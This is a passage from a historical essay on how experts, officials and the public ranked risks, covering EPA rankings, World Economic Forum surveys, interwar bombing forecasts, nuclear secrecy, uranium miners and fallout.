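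I don't think this fully explains the League's ranking, since many respondents did expect a far worse accident than the engineers did. But the comparison is a little unfair to the respondents, because the engineers' figure of 3,300 deaths left out cancers that appear years later, which respondents may have included. After Chernobyl, a guess of 10,000 deaths no longer looks absurd, although that reactor had a different design from American ones. A guess of 100,000 is still above most estimates of Chernobyl's toll.

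The researchers also asked people to rate each item on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether scientists understand it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could summarise them with two factors, which psychologists now usually call "dread" and "unknown risk". People see a dreaded hazard as catastrophic, fatal and hard to control. An unknown risk is new, poorly understood and slow to show its effects.

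Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end on every quality. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but respondents saw them as familiar, voluntary and much less likely to kill. Four things together predicted the League's and students' risk scores almost perfectly: dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and the deaths people expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' scores.

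Researchers have since repeated these ratings with longer lists of hazards, in other countries and with newer American samples. The two factors have usually reappeared, although the order of the hazards varies. Even in the original study, the public did not have a single ranking. The students and the League's members put nuclear power first, but the service club's members put it eighth.

All 30 items were already in use, so the list hardly tests how people treat distant technologies. The closest it comes to a distant risk is a rare nuclear disaster, which most of the laypeople gave more weight than the experts did. That is evidence against the idea that ordinary people always discount harms they haven't seen. They may still have worried too much, particularly since closing nuclear plants can also cause deaths if coal replaces them.

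### The EPA's staff and the Roper polls

The public ranks slow harms that involve no dramatic accident much lower. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives the example of fine particles in the air, which people fear little relative to the risk scientists report, because the damage is chronic and few people know about it. The EPA's staff found the same pattern in 1987.

The staff compared the 31 problems separately for cancer, other damage to health, ecological damage and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials. They did not combine the four comparisons, so they did not establish whether radon is worse overall than global warming. The cancer group produced a numbered list, but with a lot of guesswork. It ranked workers' exposure to chemicals joint first with radon, although it estimated about 250 cancers a year for workers and 5,000 to 20,000 for radon. The estimate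 for workers covered only four substances, but they may be exposed to more than 20,000. For abandoned waste sites, which it ranked eighth, the group extrapolated from 35 sites to about 25,000 and estimated just over 1,000 cancers a year.

The public ranked chemical waste first, yet few people seem to have thought it endangered them personally. In the Roper polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a most serious environmental problem, 36% knew of toxic waste problems in their own community, and only 16% thought any were close enough to threaten their health. Allen pointed out that the staff had looked at total harm across the country, which was limited because relatively few people lived near the sites. The public also cared that the victims had not chosen the risk, that groundwater could stay polluted for a very long time, and that somebody was to blame.

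Global warming came last of the 15 problems in the polls. Allen thought this was because its effects lay in the future and outside ordinary experience, it had many causes and no obvious culprit, and few people had heard much about it. He expected people to rank it much higher once they knew more.

The risks at the bottom of the public's list included both near and distant ones, and all were diffuse and undramatic. Indoor air pollution and chemicals in household products came tenth and eleventh, although people were exposed to both every day. No one was obviously to blame for either.

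The staff did not treat distant harm consistently either. They rated global warming high for ecological and welfare damage, but the cancer group lowered ozone depletion to seventh because future deaths were uncertain. The group noted that it would rank higher if the projections were right.

### Billions for waste, millions for climate

The agency's budget shows how far its priorities followed public opinion. In 1987 it spent several billion dollars on cleaning up waste and several million, about a thousandth as much, on indoor air pollution and climate change, according to Leslie Roberts in *Science* in 1990.

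The statutes that Morgenstern blamed left little room for change. EPA officials told Roberts that about 80% of the budget was effectively fixed by law, salaries, rent and other such expenses. The administrator technically controlled another 15%, but an official said that moving it would be politically mad because Congress had made its wishes clear. That left only about 5% that the agency could realistically reallocate.

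Still, the spending gap exaggerates the gap in protection, because digging up contaminated soil is expensive, whereas a homeowner can test for radon with a kit that Discover priced at $10. Nor does the spending gap show that money for hazardous waste had come out of the climate budget. By 1990 budgets for climate and radon were rising while funding for hazardous waste stayed relatively steady, so the neglected problems seem to have gained mostly from new money.

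### A second panel looks at the ranking

In 1989 a new head of the EPA asked its Science Advisory Board to check the staff's work. The board's 39-member committee praised the project in *Reducing Risk* (1990) but found many faults. The staff had divided up the environment according to the laws they administered, so they were comparing pollutants with sources of pollution, and both with groups of victims. They had also left out the loss of habitats and species, because no EPA programme covered it.

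The board's health experts doubted that anyone could rank health risks accurately with the data available. They named only four areas where the evidence for a high risk was strongest: outdoor air, indoor air (including radon), drinking water and chemicals at work. The ecologists were more willing to rank risks. They rated climate change, ozone depletion, habitat destruction and species loss as high risks, and put oil spills and groundwater pollution in the lowest group.

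The ecologists explicitly gave distant harms extra weight. All four of the risks they ranked as high covered very large areas, would take a long time to correct, and could do some permanent damage. The board argued that society should act early on such problems, before the data were complete, as a form of insurance. It also objected to the standard economic practice of discounting the future value of natural resources, which it blamed for policies that deplete irreplaceable resources.

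The two panels largely agreed on the worst problems, but they were not fully independent. The board started from the staff's report, and Allen, who had served on the original task force, coordinated the staff work for the review.

A third group was less connected to the agency. In November 1996 James Hammitt of Harvard surveyed 56 people at a conference on comparing risks, most of them professionals or graduate students in environmental science, law or related fields. He asked them to sort 24 risks equally into high, medium and low priorities for government, without discussing them or reading anything first. *Comparative Risk Analysis* (1997) reports that half put global warming in the high group and 31% put hazardous waste there.

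### How the staff's ranking held up

The EPA staff estimated radon deaths well in 1987. The agency's later figure of 21,000 deaths a year is just above the top of their range. The same agency produced both numbers, so the check isn't completely independent, but later studies of lung cancer patients' homes have also found a higher risk where radon levels were higher. Some radon deaths are caused by radon and smoking acting together, so reducing either could prevent them.

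The record on air pollution is better overall than the cancer list suggests. The cancer group ranked common pollutants such as particles, ozone and lead 22nd because nobody had adequately shown that they caused cancer, and said they would move up if anyone did. In 2013 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified particles in outdoor air as a cause of cancer. Fine particles also kill many people through heart disease, and the EPA's staff had already rated these pollutants high or medium when they considered more than cancer. The public also did fairly well, ranking outdoor air pollution fourth.

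The staff's judgement is most open to doubt on pesticide residues in food. They ranked residues third for cancer, based on an estimate of 6,000 cases a year that was extrapolated from evidence on seven pesticides to cover 200. The 1990 board thought the data on residues were less robust than the data on its four main health risks, and most of Hammitt's respondents put residues in the low group. The high rank may have been a false alarm, though disagreement among experts doesn't establish that.

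Waste sites are harder to score. The staff measured "residual risk", the risk that remained with existing controls in place, so the sites' low rank may partly reflect the success of those controls, which is the prevention paradox. The rank also didn't show how much another million dollars would reduce the risk. Because a small risk may be cheap to reduce when a large one has no affordable remedy, the 1990 board told the agency to look for the biggest opportunities to reduce risk, and not just the biggest risks.

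### Climate change moves up the lists

Climate change is the best test of foresight on these lists, because people ranked it when nearly all of its harm lay in the future. Specialists rated it high in 1987 and 1990, as did half of Hammitt's respondents in 1996. They were right about the direction, but none of them predicted how much damage it would do, so we can't say whether they worried the right amount.

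The public was slower to worry about climate change, and although concern rose after the Roper polls, it did not catch up with concern about other problems. Gallup (2000) found that 40% of Americans worried a great deal about global warming in 2000, compared with 35% in 1989. Over the same period, worry about rainforests rose from 42% to 51%, while worry about several other problems, including acid rain and water pollution, fell. Gallup thought that 1989 had been a high point for environmental concern partly because of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill that March. If so, one visible accident raised concern about the environment in general, even though the EPA's advisers would soon rank oil spills among the low ecological risks.

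By January 2020, respondents to the Forum's survey were ranking failure to act on climate change first by impact and second by likelihood. StrategicRisk's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* dates the dominance of climate issues in that survey from 2016, and links it to rising temperatures and disasters such as the hurricanes of 2017. So climate change reached the top partly because it was no longer only a distant risk. The early specialists deserve more credit than the later respondents because they had seen less damage.

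Specialists are not always so willing to consider remote disasters. In Hammitt's survey, 93% of respondents put asteroid and comet impacts in the low group. Yet astronomers estimated that an object at least 2 km across hits the Earth about once in a million years and would affect everyone alive. Hammitt suggested that neglecting this risk might be a mistake.

The low rank follows from counting annual deaths. Even if such an impact killed all of the roughly 270 million Americans of the time, a one-in-a-million annual chance comes to 270 expected deaths a year, less than 1% of the 40,000 who died on the roads. This calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Someone who ranks risks by expected deaths among people now alive will put most extinction risks near the bottom, unless their probability is fairly high.

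Most of the experts also ranked terrorism low (69%, against 9% who ranked it high). Five years later, the attacks of 11 September killed nearly 3,000 people. That was still under a tenth of one year's road deaths, so a ranking by average deaths would hardly change. The ranking looks worse if one counts the wars that followed, which the survey could not capture.

### Infectious disease before and after COVID-19

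The World Economic Forum sends its survey to roughly 800 people in its network. For the 2020 edition, they rated each risk from 1 to 5 both on how likely it was over the next decade and on how severe its effects would be if it happened, according to IISD's *Environmental Hazards Feature in 2020 Global Risk Report*.

Infectious disease has changed position a lot in the rankings. The positions below come from the Forum's reports, StrategicRisk, Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* and O'Rourke's (2021) *COVID Impairs Action on Top Global Risks*.

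| Edition | Position of infectious disease |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 1st by impact |
| 2007 and 2008 | In the top five by impact, as "pandemics" |
| 2015, after the Ebola epidemic | 2nd by impact |
| January 2020 | 10th by impact, outside the top ten by likelihood |
| January 2021 | 1st by impact, and 1st among dangers for the next two years |
| January 2026 | 27th on the two-year list |

StrategicRisk says the category had reached the top five only once before the pandemic, in 2015, but this seems to leave out the earlier "pandemics" entries. The Forum has changed its categories and questions over the years, so the positions are only roughly comparable.

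In January 2019 the World Economic Forum (2019) warned that the world was not prepared for a significant pandemic. Knutson (2020), in *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*, noted that every edition of the Forum's risk report had listed infectious disease. But a year after the warning, the report's survey respondents still considered at least ten other risks more likely than infectious disease. The 2020 edition was published on 15 January, eight days before the lockdown of Wuhan, and did not mention COVID-19.

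One pandemic cannot show that respondents were wrong to rate the likelihood low. If a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 happens about once a century, the chance of one in any given decade is about 10%, and respondents would have been right to call it unlikely even though it happened. The pandemic is still evidence for higher estimates. Someone who had considered 10% and 50% equally plausible estimates of that chance should now favour 50% by five to one. But nobody can convert a score of 2 or 3 out of 5 into a percentage, so we don't know which of these the respondents believed.

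They could also have ranked the risks in the right order. Extreme weather, which they ranked as the most likely risk, did occur, and so did cyberattacks. A pandemic can occur even if it is no more likely than either of these.

The impact rank is easier to criticise, because respondents were supposed to imagine that the event had happened. They ranked cyberattacks, natural disasters and a breakdown of information infrastructure above infectious disease, but nothing in those categories has since done damage on the scale of COVID-19. They also ranked weapons of mass destruction and climate change above infectious disease, and may well have been right about those.

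*Pandemic Risk Climbs on World Economic Forum Regional Risks Survey* (2020) reported that infectious disease rose 28 places to second in a separate Forum survey of business leaders during the first half of 2020. In January 2021 it came first by impact. These rankings show more about what respondents were paying attention to. Naming a pandemic as a danger for the next two years was sensible when one was under way, but it took no foresight.

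Some of the rise may have come from people learning how much damage a pandemic can do. The later falls are harder to explain that way. The Ebola epidemic pushed infectious disease to second place in 2015, and a year later it was out of the top five, though nothing had made pandemics less dangerous. Its 27th place in 2026 is partly due to the shorter horizon, and better vaccines may have reduced the danger somewhat. Even so, attention has mostly risen after an outbreak and faded when the outbreak ended, so the rankings are little help to anyone who has to fund preparations between outbreaks.

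*World Economic Forum Pandemic Is One Risk Among Many* (Heires, 2021) quotes the Forum's 2021 warning against planning for the last crisis instead of the next. O'Rourke reports that the Forum also feared the pandemic's economic and political damage would weaken the world's ability to deal with climate change, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The pandemic would then crowd out work on other risks by reducing the money and cooperation available for it. This effect did not show up in the 2021 ranking, where five of the top ten risks were still environmental.

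### AI and misinformation in the 2026 edition

The World Economic Forum now asks how severe each risk will be over two years and over ten, which makes its report unusually useful for comparing near and distant concerns. *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January 2026, gives very different lists for the two periods.

| Risk | Two-year rank | Ten-year rank |
|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation (trade wars, sanctions and the like) | 1st | 19th |
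| Misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 4th |
| Extreme weather | 4th | 1st |
| Loss of biodiversity | 26th | 2nd |
| Harmful effects of AI | 30th | 5th |

The two-year list follows the news closely. Geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places in a year of trade disputes. Most environmental risks dropped; biodiversity loss fell five places and "critical change to Earth systems" fell seven. On the ten-year list, environmental risks kept the top three places.

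The World Economic Forum reports that most environmental risks fell in both rank and severity score for the two-year horizon. The fall in rank is not by itself a sign of crowding out, because when one risk rises in rank another has to fall. The lower scores are better evidence of a real decline in short-term concern, since respondents could have raised every score at once, but they don't show that trade wars caused the decline.

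AI rose 25 places between the two lists, the most of any of the 33 risks. "Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", the category for advances such as quantum computing, rose only from 33rd to 25th. Respondents apparently saw AI as a danger of the next decade rather than the next two years. Another possible reason, according to the Forum, is that respondents counted some of AI's present harms under other headings, such as misinformation or armed conflict.

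I suspect this second explanation matters a good deal, because how a survey divides up risks can change their ranks. Hammitt's respondents rated "pollution to surface waters" high more often than almost any other environmental problem, whereas the EPA had split it into several kinds of pollution and rated none of them high. Hammitt saw no principled way to decide how finely to divide a list. If the Forum merged AI with the misinformation that AI helps to spread, the combined risk would probably rank well above 30th among risks over the next two years.

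Rankings also depend on how the question is worded. When the Forum asked respondents to pick the single risk most likely to cause a crisis in 2026, AI came eighth, with 4% of the choices, and misinformation fifth, with 7%. A small group of very worried people can put a risk in the top ten on such a question, but they have much less effect on an average severity score.

AI and misinformation each moved up one place on the ten-year list between the 2025 and 2026 editions, so neither risk seems to have displaced the other in respondents' minds. A one-place change in one survey is slight evidence, but the distraction hypothesis would predict the opposite.

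## Bombing and nuclear weapons, 1918 to 1963

Between the world wars, the British government made numerical forecasts of the harm from bombing, which many people expected to end civilisation, and spent money preparing for it. Historians can therefore compare the forecasts and preparations with what the bombs did.

### The air war that Britain expected

In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". Clement Attlee, a future prime minister, said in a debate that year that air warfare would wipe out civilisation unless governments restrained it. Ben Landau-Taylor recounts in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) that Attlee wanted to put civil aviation under international control. The disarmament conference then meeting in Geneva discussed limits on bombing, but Germany withdrew in 1933 and the talks produced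 no agreement.

Meanwhile, civil servants had to decide how many hospital beds and coffins to order. Richard Titmuss, the official historian of Britain's wartime social services, traced their figures in *The Expected Attack* and later chapters of the same history. Their main figure was 50 casualties for every ton of bombs. In 1917 and 1918, sixteen German night raids on London had killed 270 people and injured 818. The Air Staff divided these 1,088 casualties by an estimated 21 tons of bombs and rounded the result from 52 to 50. They assumed that a third would die.

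The rule of 50 casualties per ton of bombs stayed fixed while the expected weight of bombs rose from 75 tons a day in 1922 to 644 in 1937. In 1937 a government committee assumed that an attack would last 60 days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. The rule gives the same total for about 600 tons a day (600 × 60 × 50 = 1.8 million casualties).

*The Expected Consequences* lists the rule's flaws. The 1,088 casualties included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush to a shelter. Two unusually bad raids accounted for over 40% of the total. A constant rate also made no sense for a long attack, because people would flee the city and each later bomb would cause fewer casualties. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments were still using the rule without knowing where it had come from.

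Better figures existed. German raids across Britain in the First World War had caused 16 casualties per ton of bombs. In 1938 the Home Office raised its own rate to 72, using reports of a few terrible days in Barcelona during the Spanish Civil War. About six months later it received data for almost the entire war, which showed 17 casualties per ton in the city. When the Germans bombed London and other large British cities in 1940 and 1941, the rate was between 15 and 20. The First World War figure was close partly by luck, since many of those bombs fell outside crowded areas, but the later Barcelona figure was good reason to think the rule was too high.

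*Arithmetic of Stress* compares the forecasts with the results.

| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start of heavy bombing | At the outbreak of war | A year later, in September 1940 |
| Bombs on London | Close to 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
| Civilians killed in Britain | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in more than five years |
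| People made homeless | Hardly considered | About 2.25 million by June 1941 |

Germany eventually dropped about 71,000 tons of bombs on the United Kingdom, roughly twice what the 60-day forecast assumed. So the planners were mainly wrong about how fast the bombs would come and how many people each ton would kill.

British authorities also misjudged how people would behave. In 1938 a committee of eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which implied 3 to 4 million cases of panic, hysteria and other neuroses in six months. The police asked for some 17,000 soldiers to control the crowds leaving London. In May 1939 a psychiatrist from Barcelona told the Ministry of Health that he had seen no marked rise in acute mental illness there, and when the raids came the British panicked far less than expected. The authorities had failed to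 prepare for homelessness. Each ton of bombs on a built-up area drove about 80 people out of their homes temporarily and another 35 permanently.

### Which preparations were useful

Some preparations are worth making even if the forecast behind them is ten times too high. Britain needed shelters, rescue parties and first aid posts whether bombing caused 15 casualties per ton or 50. The precautions may also account for some of the gap between forecast and result, which would be another example of the prevention paradox. Titmuss thought that protection explained part of the gap, but that the gap was too wide to be explained by technical reasons alone.

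Evacuation had mixed results. The government planned to move about 3.5 million people and moved about 1.5 million in the first days of September 1939. No bombs came, and by January 1940 around 900,000 had gone back, according to the government history blog's *Child evacuees in the Second World War* (2019). According to *Evacuation and the Social Services*, ministers recorded that moving mothers with young children had largely failed. But distance did protect people. During the heaviest raids, the casualty rate in inner London's outermost boroughs was about a third of that in the central ones.

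Gas masks are harder to judge. Factories had made 19.5 million mask containers by the end of 1937, and Germany never used gas against British cities. The masks may have helped to deter it, or German leaders may have been more afraid that Britain would retaliate with gas. The government's early emphasis on gas also left officials knowing very little about the weapons that Germany did use. Scientists had studied defence against gas for years, while ministers would not pay for research on high explosive and incendiary bombs.

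The hospital plan did the most harm. Over about two days in September 1939, hospitals in England and Wales sent home about 140,000 patients to make room for air-raid casualties. They included 7,000 to 8,000 people with tuberculosis, nearly 30% of those in residential treatment. Some were still infectious and returned to crowded homes with young children. *Hospitals in Transition* quotes a hospital social worker who saw patients with operable cancer go home untreated and wrote of a nation inflicting "untold suffering on itself as precaution against potential suffering". Over the whole war, hospitals treated about 40% fewer civilian air-raid casualties than the number of patients they had sent home in those two days.

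This is a clear case of crowding out. The supply of beds was fixed in the short run, so each bed held for a forecast casualty was unavailable to a sick person. But the forecast caused only part of the harm. The Ministry of Health had expected hospitals to free about 100,000 beds, and doctors freed 40,000 more than that. The government also paid London's voluntary hospitals (charities that were often in debt) £100,000 a week to keep beds empty, which gave them a reason to resist when the ministry asked them to readmit the sick. The payments kept beds empty long after the forecast had proved wrong. *Hospitals for the Sick* reports that in 1942 an official found a hospital with 75 vacant casualty beds and a long waiting list.

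By the middle of 1940 the emergency scheme had distributed over 100,000 new beds, along with X-ray machines and surgical equipment. It had also released more than 1,000 small or unsuitable institutions to resume their ordinary work. Some civilian patients benefited from the better equipment, although air raid casualties and soldiers kept priority throughout the war. If the government had tested its casualty rule in 1938, it could have built the new beds without emptying so many old ones.

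The overestimate may have harmed British diplomacy too. Winston Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine frightful slaughter in London if they quarrelled with Hitler. Historians disagree about how much this fear explains why Britain agreed to the surrender of Czech territory at Munich in 1938, since Britain was also short of allies and modern fighters, and most of the public wanted peace.

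### Germany and Japan

Interwar planners overestimated what Germany could do to Britain in 1939, as British deaths showed, but they were right that bombers could kill civilians in enormous numbers. Richard Overy estimates that bombing killed around 600,000 civilians across Europe, and it killed several hundred thousand more in Japan. On a single night in March 1945, American aircraft dropped about 1,700 tons of incendiary bombs on Tokyo and killed between 80,000 and 100,000 people. That is 50 to 60 deaths per ton, at least three times the 17 or so that the British rule implied. Churchill had told Parliament in 1934 that incendiary bombs were the most dangerous form of air attack.

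Baldwin had gone much further and told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, which it did not. These fears about bombing therefore included a false prediction of collapse, a large overestimate for one country, and a broadly correct expectation that cities would burn.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard, whom AI Impacts used as its benchmark for early action, had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron could split or transform an atom in a way that released two more neutrons, each of those could do the same, and the energy would grow explosively. He did not know which element would work, but he patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought the reaction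 would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was considering then.

German and Austrian scientists discovered at the end of 1938 that neutrons split uranium. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Szilard then asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, for secrecy, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an improbable weapon and Szilard by assuming that it would work and taking precautions.

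In March 1939 the Columbia group found that splitting uranium released about two neutrons, so a chain reaction looked barely possible. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Szilard's friends persuaded British physicists and another American laboratory to support the delay, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had already published its first results and would not stop. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle and doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. He had also seen a news release that wrongly reported that Americans had already published the same discovery. On 22 April the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. In response, physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments within weeks, and Soviet physicists may have done the same. Weart concludes that the effort at this stage "failed disastrously".

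A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, went better. Szilard got Fermi's group to withhold its finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant a reactor could use carbon to slow neutrons down and keep a chain reaction going. He also persuaded another physicist to hold back a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. By the summer Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had arranged for journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication, and his committee held back the sensitive ones without a government order.

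German scientists mismeasured carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war. Later historians are more doubtful, because at least one German physicist suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and army officials thought purer carbon would cost too much. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a case study by Katja Grace, concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project somewhat, but this may not have mattered because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, rates the campaign as one of the two most successful of its kind. That seems fair for the censorship of 1940 but too generous for the attempt of 1939.

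The difference between the two years was mostly the war, a near risk that made precautions against the distant risk of a bomb seem reasonable. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Szilard's reasoning about the bomb had hardly changed, but Germany had overrun France in the meantime.

Secrecy could also reveal that a project existed. When Soviet physicists published a new result on uranium in June 1940, the lack of an American response helped convince them that the United States had a secret project.

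### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller, who was working on the design of the bomb, raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. This would release more heat, making more nuclei fuse, and the fire would spread round the world. Robert Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who checked the calculation, said decades later that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" (*The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Nautilus).

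Bethe's estimates showed that the bomb's temperature and pressure would be too low to ignite the atmosphere. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not call ignition impossible, according to Physics Today. In 1946, a year after the first test, Teller and two colleagues wrote a fuller analysis. In place of the missing data, they assumed the worst case, that nuclei reacted whenever they collided, and compared the energy the reactions would produce with the energy the hot gas would lose. Even at 11 billion degrees, the gas lost about a thousand times more energy than it gained, according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. A fission bomb briefly reaches tens of millions of degrees.

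The fear that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere was a false alarm, and the physicists handled it well. Checking it took only a few people's time, which was clearly worthwhile for a danger to everyone alive. They based their conclusion on physics rather than on the outcome of the first test, though they could have written out the full analysis before that test instead of afterwards. The popular story that Compton would accept any risk below three in a million comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck. The 1946 report contains no such probability.

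The same physicists missed a smaller but real danger. The bomb's neutrons turn some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon, which lasts for thousands of years and enters every living thing. Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* quotes the physicist Michael Wiescher, who points out this oversight.

### The Franck Report

In June 1945 seven scientists at the University of Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent the American government a report on what would follow the war. They argued against a surprise attack on Japan, which they expected to start an arms race, and proposed showing the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome America's head start and eight to ten years to draw level.

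The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had thought it might take up to 20 years. The committee expected the Soviet Union to catch up too soon, since its arsenal did not match the American one in numbers until the 1970s, but it correctly predicted an arms race. By the mid-1980s, the two countries and their allies had about 70,000 warheads. *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* (Glaser, 2025) reports that, after decades of cuts, the world total has begun to rise for the first time since the Cold War.

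The committee correctly predicted the arms race, but its advice might not have prevented it. Soviet spies had already reported on the American project, and Stalin's own programme had begun during the war. Historians still disagree about whether a demonstration, which nobody tried, or an early offer to share control of the technology would have made any difference.

### The miners who dug the uranium

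While scientists argued about a future war, mining uranium for the bomb was already harming miners. Two German doctors had reported lung cancer among miners at Schneeberg, in Saxony, in 1879. By the 1930s many European researchers suspected that radon, the radioactive gas that uranium ore gives off, was the cause, and Germany and Czechoslovakia were compensating miners for the disease.

Uranium mining boomed in the American Southwest in the late 1940s, and many of the miners were Navajo. The US Public Health Service began to study the miners in 1950 and soon found dangerous levels of radon in the mines. It knew that ventilation would lower these levels, but it depended on mine owners for access. Its researchers agreed not to alarm the miners, so most did not learn that the work could give them cancer. The federal government set its first radiation limit for these mines in 1967, and Congress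 did not provide compensation until 1990. In a federal study of about 4,100 of the miners, roughly four times as many died of lung cancer as expected, an excess of several hundred deaths. The Soviet-run mines in East Germany employed far more people, and German authorities have since recognised thousands of lung cancers among them as caused by the work.

The wartime project's preoccupation with the bomb can't explain why it took radiation much more seriously in its plants than in the mines that supplied them, since that preoccupation applied to both. *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation* (Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager, 2025) describes how the project hired specialists, called "health physicists", to monitor its workers' exposure. They drew on the case of the "radium girls", factory workers who had developed bone cancer after licking brushes dipped in luminous paint.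 Plants later gave workers sealed boxes with built-in gloves for handling dangerous material. Protection was still far from perfect, and the project's doctors even injected unwitting patients with plutonium.

The way responsibility was divided explains more of the failure to warn miners. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the nuclear weapons programme after the war, was the only legal buyer of American uranium, but it maintained that it had no authority over safety until the ore had left the mine. It wanted ore quickly and feared bad publicity, and in 1952 it objected when a government cancer specialist planned to speak about the danger to miners. Some defenders of the officials have argued that the European evidence was uncertain because those miners also breathed arsenic and dust, but this uncertainty was a reason to do more research and hardly justified withholding a warning.

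Production pressure explains only part of the delay in protecting uranium miners. By the late 1950s the AEC had more uranium than it needed and was limiting its purchases, yet the federal standard was still about ten years away. Companies did not want to pay for ventilation, state inspectors were weak, and the miners had little political power. Fear of a Soviet bomb contributed to the delay by driving the government's rush to buy uranium and much of its secrecy. There is little evidence that campaigns against nuclear war drew sympathy away from the miners, whom hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of.

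### Fallout and the 1963 treaty

Fallout from bomb tests reached nearly everyone. In March 1954 Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, contaminated inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said the fallout was "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way" to people, animals or crops.

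By then scientists had good reason to think that no dose of radiation was certain to be safe. Hermann Muller had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations, and in 1946 the main American committee on radiation limits replaced the term "tolerance dose" with "permissible dose", implicitly accepting that any dose might be harmful. Lindee and colleagues describe how the AEC kept some findings secret and dismissed scientific critics as emotional. Its officials thought that public fear of radiation would weaken the country's readiness for nuclear war. Preparation for a distant danger therefore did hurt people facing a present one, but mostly because officials withheld information from them.

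Nobody can identify who died from fallout, because the cancers it causes look like any others. US government scientists have estimated about 11,000 extra cancer deaths among Americans alive during or after the testing. In 1991 International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a campaigning group of doctors, estimated 430,000 cancer deaths worldwide by 2000 and 2.4 million eventually. The second estimate is much higher partly because it covers every country and adds up tiny doses over thousands of years. Both estimates depend on the assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose, even when doses are small. In 1990, almost 40 years after the Nevada tests began, Congress began to compensate some Americans who had lived downwind of them.

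The public objected much sooner. By the late 1950s parents were sending their children's baby teeth to researchers, who measured the radioactive strontium in them, and thousands of scientists had signed a petition against testing. Meanwhile, governments had made almost no progress on wider disarmament. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

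The treaty banned the tests that produced most of the fallout, which suggests that fallout motivated it. Toshihiro Higuchi, whose history Lindee and colleagues draw on, traces the treaty to disputes over whether governments could call this contamination "permissible". Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, gives much of the credit to protest. Verification could also explain the treaty's terms. Each side could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but a ban on underground tests would have required inspections that the two sides could not agree on. Marc Trachtenberg, who studies Cold War diplomacy, connects the treaty to a wider settlement over Germany and its access to nuclear weapons. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both leaders.

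These accounts are compatible. Diplomacy and detection help to explain why governments could reach an agreement in 1963, but alarm about fallout seems necessary to explain why they had spent years negotiating about tests in particular. Concern about a near risk seems to have supported action on a distant one, because the present harm from fallout gave people a reason to press for limits on a weapon whose worst danger lay in the future.

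The effect did not last. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after the treaty, and both superpowers went on building warheads. The historian Paul Boyer described how American activism against nuclear weapons faded after 1963, partly because people thought the danger had receded and partly because the Vietnam War became the main cause of protest. Removing the fallout, which people could detect in their children's teeth, protected their health but also made the remaining danger harder to notice.

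### The argument from failed apocalypses

There has been no nuclear war since 1945, and Landau-Taylor counts nuclear catastrophe among a century of predicted technological disasters that did not happen. His list runs from the interwar fear of new weapons through overpopulation and resource exhaustion to global warming and AI. In his account, intellectuals typically show that a catastrophe is possible in principle, popular writers then claim it will happen soon, and the public loses interest after twenty or thirty years, though nobody has refuted the original argument. He concludes that readers should demand a complete argument before believing the next such prediction, but grants that each one must be judged on its technical merits.

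The pattern is real, and Baldwin's speech fits it well. Every confident prediction of when civilisation would end has been wrong. This record is much weaker evidence on whether people were wrong to fear that a nuclear war might happen.

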